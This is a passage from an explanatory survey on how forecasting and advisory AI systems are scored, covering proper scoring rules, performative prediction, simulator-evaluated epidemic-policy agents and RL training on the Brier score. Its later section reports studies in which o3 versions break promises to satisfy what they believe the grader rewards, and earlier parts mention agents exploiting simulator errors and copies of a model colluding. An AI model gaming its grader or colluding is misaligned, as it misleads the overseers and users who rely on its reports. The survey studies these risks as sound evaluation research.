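Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every score that works in this setting amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. In the campaign example, each share pays 1 if the campaign succeeds, and the price rises as the adviser buys more. An adviser who thinks success is 60% likely keeps buying until the price reaches 0.60. The purchase therefore reveals the adviser's belief, and owning shares gives the adviser a reason to recommend the better campaign. If there are several advisers, the agency shouldn't let any of them bet against the campaign, because they would profit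 from its failure.

They also prove that such a score can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value to the decision-maker. Suppose one campaign is certain to vaccinate 50,000 people, while another is equally likely to vaccinate 100,000 or nobody. The score can elicit the average of 50,000 but gives the adviser no reason to reveal that the second campaign might vaccinate nobody. If the score also rewarded an accurate forecast of the spread of possible results, the adviser would favor whichever campaign was easier to predict.

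An agency that needs to know the risk could split the job between two systems. The first recommends an action and gets a reward that depends on the result. The second forecasts the result of the recommended action and gets an ordinary proper score. As long as the agency always follows the recommendation, the second system can't influence the choice and has no incentive to misreport. But this requires two well-informed systems that don't collude, and collusion may be hard to prevent if both are copies of the same model.

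*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring several predictors against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes with their predictions, even when the environment rewarded it. In models that already manipulated outcomes, this training removed the behavior faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it did. These results are encouraging, but the toy environment is very different from a chatbot with millions of users.

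All these scores also need someone to put a number on the result, which is easier for a company's profits than for a patient's health. Chen and Kash assume that the adviser cares only about the score, but a consultant who would win the contract to run campaign B also has a reason to favor B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scores that encourage honesty from advisers with a stake in the decision. An evaluator of a commercial chatbot would first have to find out whether its developer has such a stake, for example by earning money from the products the chatbot recommends.

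### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts even if it contains no recommendation. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this "performative prediction" and worked out some of its mathematics.

Take an epidemic warning. Suppose a region will have 150 hospital admissions next week if nobody issues a forecast, but people become more careful when the forecast is higher. If the published forecast is f, then

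admissions = 150 − f/2.

If nobody reacted to the forecast, 150 patients would be admitted. When the forecast is 150, people react and only 75 patients arrive, so the error is 75. A forecast of 100 leads to 100 admissions and has no error. An evaluator who scores accuracy will therefore prefer the forecast of 100, although the forecast of 150 keeps 25 more people out of hospital.

The forecast of 150 is still a useful estimate of what would happen if people carried on as before. An agency could publish both numbers with clear labels, but it could score only the 100, because nobody would see the week in which people carried on as before.

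Now suppose the forecaster updates the model after each wave to predict the same number of admissions as in that wave. A first forecast of 150 leads to 75 admissions, then 112.5, then about 94, and the numbers settle at 100. If people reacted four times as strongly, so that admissions were 300 − 2f, a forecast of 100 would still come true. But a first forecast of 110 would lead to 80 admissions, then 140, then 20, and the errors would keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the forecast and the loss function meets certain conditions.

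They also distinguished a forecast that is best given the situation it creates from one that has the lowest error of all possible forecasts, counting the effects of each. Scoring forecasters by the second standard can reward manipulation. If an alarming forecast leads to a lockdown with about 20 admissions every week, and a calm one leaves admissions swinging between 50 and 150, the alarming forecast will have the lower error. The forecaster can therefore have the same incentive as the vaccination adviser, even without giving explicit advice.

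Many targets don't have this problem. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, though it does affect how many people are caught in a flood. An evaluator worried about performative effects can score the rain forecasts and separately study how people respond to them.

### Epidemic-policy agents scored in simulators

Researchers who can't observe what would have happened under a different policy often simulate it. Two systems from 2026 use language models to recommend epidemic policies, and the large benefits reported for them all come from simulations.

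*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each US state a language-model agent that manages travel from other states. In the main strategy, the agents decide how to spread trips over the next several weeks but can't reduce the total number. A simulator then calculates how COVID-19 would have spread between April and December 2020.

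For five states, the researchers report 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than under the real policies. Their headline figures across states are 39.0% and 27.0%. These are very large effects for a change in the timing of travel when the virus was already spreading within every state. They depend on the simulator's model of transmission, which gives each state a fixed rate fitted to past data, so people in the simulation don't become less careful when cases fall. Real people might become less careful, as in the warning example, and some of the benefit would disappear.

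Shi and colleagues also report that infections would have been about half as high after another 180 days. They got this figure by extrapolating linearly from the average daily increase over the last 14 days, so it adds no evidence about how the policies would have worked in 2021. They acknowledge that political obstacles and imperfect compliance could make real results differ from simulated ones.

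*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a wider choice of measures, including masks, testing and school closures. A neural network trained on past epidemics predicts what would happen under each policy. In an eight-week test on the first Omicron wave, predicted hospitalisations were 59% lower under the agent's policies than under the measures that states actually took. But the predictions came from the same network that the agent had used to improve its policies.

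The researchers recognised that the agent might be exploiting the network's mistakes. A second dataset came from a conventional epidemic simulator, and they reran the policies in that simulator. The six methods they compared stayed in the same order, and the agent's reduction in hospitalisations rose from 22.0% to 25.5%. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't just exploiting the network's errors on that dataset.

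The simulator check is weaker evidence about real epidemics because the simulator also produced the network's training data, so its results and the network's reflect the same assumptions about how well interventions work. One comparison model in *EpiWorld* copies the simulator's formula, in which measures at full intensity cut transmission by 70%. If the real figure is 30%, neither test would reveal the error. No such simulator exists for the real Omicron data, so the researchers could not repeat even this check on the 59% figure.

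In real data, strict rules and high admissions appear together because states often tightened their rules when hospitals were filling up. Memon and colleagues note that past epidemic curves are partly the result of earlier policies. A network that predicts those curves well may still be wrong about what a different policy would have done.

Their own results show how an agent can adapt to a particular model's bias. Their system extracts "lessons" from simulated epidemics to improve later recommendations. When they used lessons learned with the Omicron network on the network for the simulated data, hospitalisations in five states were 12.1% higher on average than without the lessons. Nevada accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. The researchers explain that the Omicron network predicted too many hospitalisations, and one of the lessons had corrected for this. The other network predicted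 too few, so the same correction made its error worse.

Suppose a simulator assumes that closing schools cuts admissions by 30% and that masks cut them by 20%. An agent that recommends closing schools will rank above one that recommends masks. If closing schools actually cuts admissions by 10% and masks do cut them by 20%, the ranking is wrong, and running more simulations will only make the evaluator more confident in it.

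Evaluators can reduce this risk by scoring agents in several simulators that make different assumptions, including some the developers never had access to. They can also test each simulator on real policy changes that it was not fitted to. The score should include the harm the measures cause, because a score based only on hospitalisations gives an agent no credit for keeping schools open. Where officials are undecided about a measure, they could introduce it in some randomly chosen regions a few weeks before others. Comparing admissions between the two groups of regions would then show how well the simulator had predicted the measure's effect.

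## When systems are tuned to what is easy to score

An epidemic-policy agent that has adapted to one simulator's bias can give worse advice in another. Forecasting systems can adapt to a score in a similar way, and this happens by four routes:

- Builders try many versions of a system and keep the one with the best published score.
- Training adjusts a model to improve the score directly.
- Forecasters report something other than what they believe because it scores better.
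- Evaluators drop targets that are slow or expensive to resolve, so builders have little reason to work on them.

None of these requires bad faith. A proper score removes the reward for misreporting, but it does little about the other three.

### Choosing programs by their score

Google's ERA takes selection by score further than any human team could. Aygün and colleagues designed it for what they call a "scorable task", in which it writes forecasting programs and searches for the ones whose output scores best. For COVID-19 admissions, the score is the WIS. For GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 28 time-series datasets, it is the forecast error relative to a simple seasonal baseline.

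Anything the score leaves out has no influence on the search. A COVID-19 program gets no credit for predicting the week of the peak two months ahead, or for using a method that health officials can follow. Aygün and colleagues distinguish better prediction from "genuine scientific discovery", which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes. They say they mostly chose problems a computer could score.

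A large search also makes the winner look better than it is. If 1,000 programs are equally good but luck affects each one's score independently, the best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than that program's true performance. Testing the winner on new data removes this advantage. ERA's developers did this in genomics by running the search on one dataset and testing the resulting programs on a separate benchmark. Of the 87 programs, 40 beat every method on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so ERA had found more than quirks of the search data. But the test used the same kind of measures as the search, so it can't show whether the programs are better in other ways.

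For GIFT-Eval, ERA also wrote a single general-purpose program by searching for a better average score across the whole benchmark. The program includes a holiday calendar for the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia. The calendar presumably suits the benchmark's data, but it wouldn't help a hospital in Brazil.

### FluSight's credit for near misses

Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a "multibin" log score, which gave forecasters credit for probability they placed near the outcome. For the peak week, evaluators added up the probabilities for the correct week and the weeks on either side, then took the logarithm. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) gives the example of a forecast with 10% on week 19, 30% on week 20 and 20% on week 21. If the peak comes in week 20, the score is ln 0.6 = −0.51. The best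 possible score is 0.

The multibin logarithmic score gives credit for near misses, which seems reasonable because a forecast that is off by one week may be good enough for a hospital. But it also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, as Bracher (2019) showed in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*. In one of his examples, a forecaster thinks the peak will probably come in week 4 but could come as early as week 2 or as late as week 6.

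| Peak week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/12 | 3/12 | 4/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| Credit for reporting the belief | 4/12 | 8/12 | 10/12 | 8/12 | 4/12 |
| Best report | 0 | 3/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 | 0 |
| Credit for the best report | 3/12 | 9/12 | 12/12 | 9/12 | 3/12 |

Given the forecaster's beliefs, the honest report has an expected score of −0.447, and the report with the highest expected score has −0.375. The higher-scoring report rules out weeks 2 and 6, although the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the peak will come in one of them.

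This works because each credit in the last row of the table is exactly three times the forecaster's belief. The multibin score blurs every report across neighbouring weeks and then applies the ordinary log score, which is best when the blurred report matches the belief. A forecaster therefore scores best by submitting a report that is sharper than the belief and that the blurring turns back into it.

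The distortion can also change which week is reported as most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance and week 3 a 20% chance, with the rest on later weeks. The best-scoring report puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2. An official who read that report would expect the peak a week later than the forecaster does.

Bracher then applied the same adjustment to real forecasts for the 2016–17 season from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest teams. The average score improved on all seven national targets. For illness one week ahead, where the rule gave credit for anything within half a percentage point, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19. That is equivalent to raising the typical probability placed near the outcome from 74% to 83%, a larger gap than that between Models F and G in the 2015–16 results. The adjusted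 forecasts were sets of separate spikes, which Bracher thought public health experts were unlikely to find useful.

He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But teams commonly tune their models by choosing the settings that would have scored best on past seasons, and this could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, including staff at the CDC, replied in a letter titled *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. They had previously argued that the multibin score measures "accuracy of practical significance". The score also changes little when agencies revise their data. These advantages help when explaining results to officials, but they don't require ranking teams by the score. Bracher suggested ranking teams by a proper score and reporting measures that are easier to interpret alongside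 it.

FluSight later replaced the multibin score with the capped log score, which was still improper. When it switched to hospital admissions, it adopted the WIS, which is proper. Reich co-wrote the article in which Bracher and colleagues explained the WIS.

### Contests with one prize

Even a proper score can encourage exaggeration if only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and a rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. Reporting 95% instead would worsen the first forecaster's expected Brier score but raise their estimated chance of winning to 80%, because they would then win if the event happens.

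Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then looked for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

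½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%, so honesty is better.

A lottery on a single event awards the prize almost at random. Organisers can instead hold a separate lottery for each of many events and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough events, this almost always picks the most accurate forecaster, but it guarantees honest forecasts only if news about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another. Influenza peaks in neighbouring states, for example, don't meet that condition.

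### Training language models on the Brier score

Developers can also train a model on the score itself. In reinforcement learning, a language model gives several answers to a question, a program assigns each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on yes/no questions from Polymarket and about ten times as many synthetic ones. The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed. They then tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

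| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model, which was probably far smaller than o1, beat it on both measures but remained well behind the market.

The standard training method did much worse because it undermined the proper score. The method divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, so that easy and hard questions have similar influence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. The table shows how far the reward for the 100% answer is above the average of the two rewards.

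| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

With the original rewards, which are a proper score, the model learns to prefer 90%. After the division, the rewards depend only on which answer did better and how often, so they are no longer a proper score and the model learns to answer 100%.

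Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward depended only on the final probability, so the researchers had to add penalties for unreadable text.

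Later work has found similar gains. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 questions, and it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. Training cut its calibration error by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128, and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to almost 100%. These were the largest and most reliable improvements, so much of the benefit came from better-calibrated confidence and from almost always submitting a forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight consecutive days, with the Brier score as the reward, and reports that their forecasts improved.

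A single outcome is a noisy reward, because a good forecast of 80% is still on the wrong side one time in five. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore rewarded models for matching prices in busy prediction markets, and reports that they learned better this way than from final outcomes. However, a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes.

### Whether the gains carry over

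Most of these studies tested models on the same kind of yes/no question used in training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared yes/no questions with free-form ones, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. For the free-form questions, the model gives its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right and −q² if it is wrong, and higher scores are better.

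They trained three copies of one model on equal numbers of questions.

| Training questions | Score on free-form questions | Yes/no questions from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | – |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on yes/no questions hardly helped with free-form ones, and vice versa. This is the most direct evidence that the gains from tuning on a forecast score can be narrow. However, the yes/no questions came from the prediction platform Manifold and the free-form ones came from *Forbes* articles, so the difference in topics may also have mattered.

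Calibration carried over better. The final model, trained on both formats, also became better calibrated on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its long-range forecasts became more consistent with each other overall, by 15% on one measure and 4% on another in the detailed results (the main text gives 44% and 19%). But it got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, with violations rising by 46% on the first measure.

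When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became so overconfident that its average score fell below zero, the score it would have got by always stating zero confidence. When they rewarded only the score above, about 40% of the model's answers were "Unknown", given with almost no confidence. An honest forecaster whose best guess has probability p of being right has an expected score of p². A guess with a 10% chance is worth only 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to look for one. Adding a separate point for a correct answer raises this to 0.11 without changing which probability is best to report. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

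Rewarding good decisions doesn't necessarily produce good probabilities. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on small games in which a key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the right choice. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible strategy. But the models' behaviour moved away from the ideal beliefs and towards whatever earned the reward. When the hammer was rarely needed, training cut the small probability the models gave it by a quarter to a half. The games weren't forecasting questions, but a forecaster of rare disasters could have the same problem if its training examples almost never included one.

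### Targets that evaluators leave out

Chandak and colleagues' dataset also shows how convenience can narrow a set of targets. They used language models to write about 745,000 questions from news articles and kept 7% of them. They dropped many for good reasons, such as the article not giving a clear answer. But a filter on the type of answer, which excluded numbers, cut the set from 150,500 questions to 62,279. About 65% of the remaining answers were names of people or places. The researchers also left numerical questions out of their FutureX test, and they did not train on long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them. A model built this way is trained on many questions about who will win an election but hardly any about turnout.

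Something similar happened in epidemic forecasting. FluSight scored forecasts of the peak's timing and height from its first challenge, in 2013–14, until the 2019–20 season. The *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers only forecasts of weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Bracher and colleagues explain that peaks are hard to define for a new disease, which has no regular season. They suggest scoring the highest weekly number within a moving window instead, which would preserve some of the information hospitals need.

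FluSight has since restored the peak targets as optional. But if organisers drop a target for a few seasons, teams may stop maintaining the models that were good at it, and few may then be able to forecast it well.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they could keep a promise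 or break it to finish.

| | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The 87% is close to how often this version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the main effect was to make it honest when it had learned that the grader favoured honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side with the grader more.

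The result may not hold for every model. For a course project, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. The intuition is that training reinforces a task-specific trick only when that kind of task comes up, but every task can reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader will reward.

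Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues tested forecasting systems. If the reward depends only on whether an event happened, a model can satisfy its grader only by predicting the event. The concern that a model will satisfy its grader without being right is greater when another model does the grading. Chandak and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether free-form answers were correct, and a forecaster could in principle learn to write answers that this judge accepts too easily. The concern is greater still for advice, where the grader's opinion is often the only score available.

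### How much a good score prevents

There is a strong case that tuning to a score is mostly harmless when the score is proper, the target matters to users and the outcome comes from an independent source, because the only way to improve the expected score is then to forecast better. For example, a team that works to lower its weighted interval score for hospital admissions is doing what hospitals would want.

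Skill also often carries over between targets. The Delphi group had the best overall FluSight results for four seasons in a row, across seven targets. Google's later system, which also searches for programs with a low WIS, did well in real time on three viruses. Turtel and colleagues' model, trained only on the Brier score, made $52 from simulated one-share bets on every test question, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of its profit came from questions on which the market was unsure.

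These are good reasons not to distrust every high score, but most of this evidence comes from closely related tasks. The simulated bets used the same forecasts of the same questions, and the three viruses shared a data format and a score. When Chandak and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the gains mostly disappeared. A legitimate score can also have unwanted effects. Training AI weather models on squared error improves the average forecast but blurs storms. A proper score therefore protects well against dishonest reports of the quantity it measures, but much less against neglect of what it doesn't measure.

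### Telling transfer from narrow tuning

An evaluator can compare a system before and after tuning, on several kinds of test at once.

| Where the tuned system improves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only on the data used to select or train it | Overfitting |
| On new cases of the scored target, but not on other targets | Narrow tuning |
| On other targets too | Transfer |
| In calibration but not in discrimination | The system mainly learned how confident to be |

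For an influenza system tuned on weekly admissions, the other targets could be the peak week and the season total. The evaluator should choose them before seeing any results, since a system that improves on one of twenty extra targets may have done so by chance.

The calibration comparison needs a further control, because a developer can often correct overconfidence easily without retraining the model. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommend comparing training on a proper score with a separate calibration step that uses the same model, data and amount of computing. They also note that nobody had tested whether one model's gains from training on news questions carried over to betting real money or to expert tournaments.

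Systems like ERA allow another test because they keep every program they try. An evaluator could score these programs on peak forecasts as well as on the WIS. If both scores improve throughout the search, the WIS is a good guide to peak forecasting. If the WIS keeps improving while the peak forecasts get worse, the search has gone on too long for anyone who needs peak forecasts.

### Safeguards and their costs

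Organisers can keep some targets secret. Chandak and colleagues did not look at their test results until the end, and took the test questions from different news outlets than the training questions. A forecast hub could collect full trajectories and decide privately which features to score. The drawback is that teams can't prepare answers they don't know they will need, and a submission that is best under the announced score may do badly on a secret one. The target also stops being secret once the organisers publish the results.

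Real-time scoring prevents builders from basing their choices on outcomes that have already happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a model whose training finished by August 25, 2026, and whose test questions came from Polymarket markets that opened on August 31 or later. As with other live tests, evaluators must wait for the questions to resolve before they can score the forecasts.

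Rotating the questions makes it harder to tune a system to a fixed list, but it also makes scores from different years harder to compare. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, developers who respond by training on a wider variety of questions may make their models more likely to learn general ways of pleasing a grader.

To stop teams from avoiding hard targets, organisers can require a forecast for each one. This is easy with language models. During training, Turtel and colleagues gave any answer without a valid probability the worst possible Brier score. The requirement is a greater burden on volunteer teams, and a small group without a peak model may leave the hub or submit a careless guess. A hub could limit the burden by requiring peak forecasts only in the first few weeks of the season, when they are most useful.

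Evaluators can also check scores that nobody used for training or selection. Chandak and colleagues graded their final tests with a different language model from the one that gave the rewards, in case the forecaster had learned to exploit the first. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers. In its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC ranked influenza models by relative WIS but also reported coverage, or how often a model's intervals contained the outcome. Models with high coverage often, but not always, had the best relative WIS. Coverage was lowest on December 30, 2023, around the peak in admissions, and a season's average WIS could easily obscure that low point.

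Coverage would be a poor way to rank teams. A team could get exactly 95% coverage by forecasting between zero and a million admissions in 19 weeks out of 20, and an impossible range in the twentieth. If teams begin to choose their models by coverage, the organisers will need a different check.
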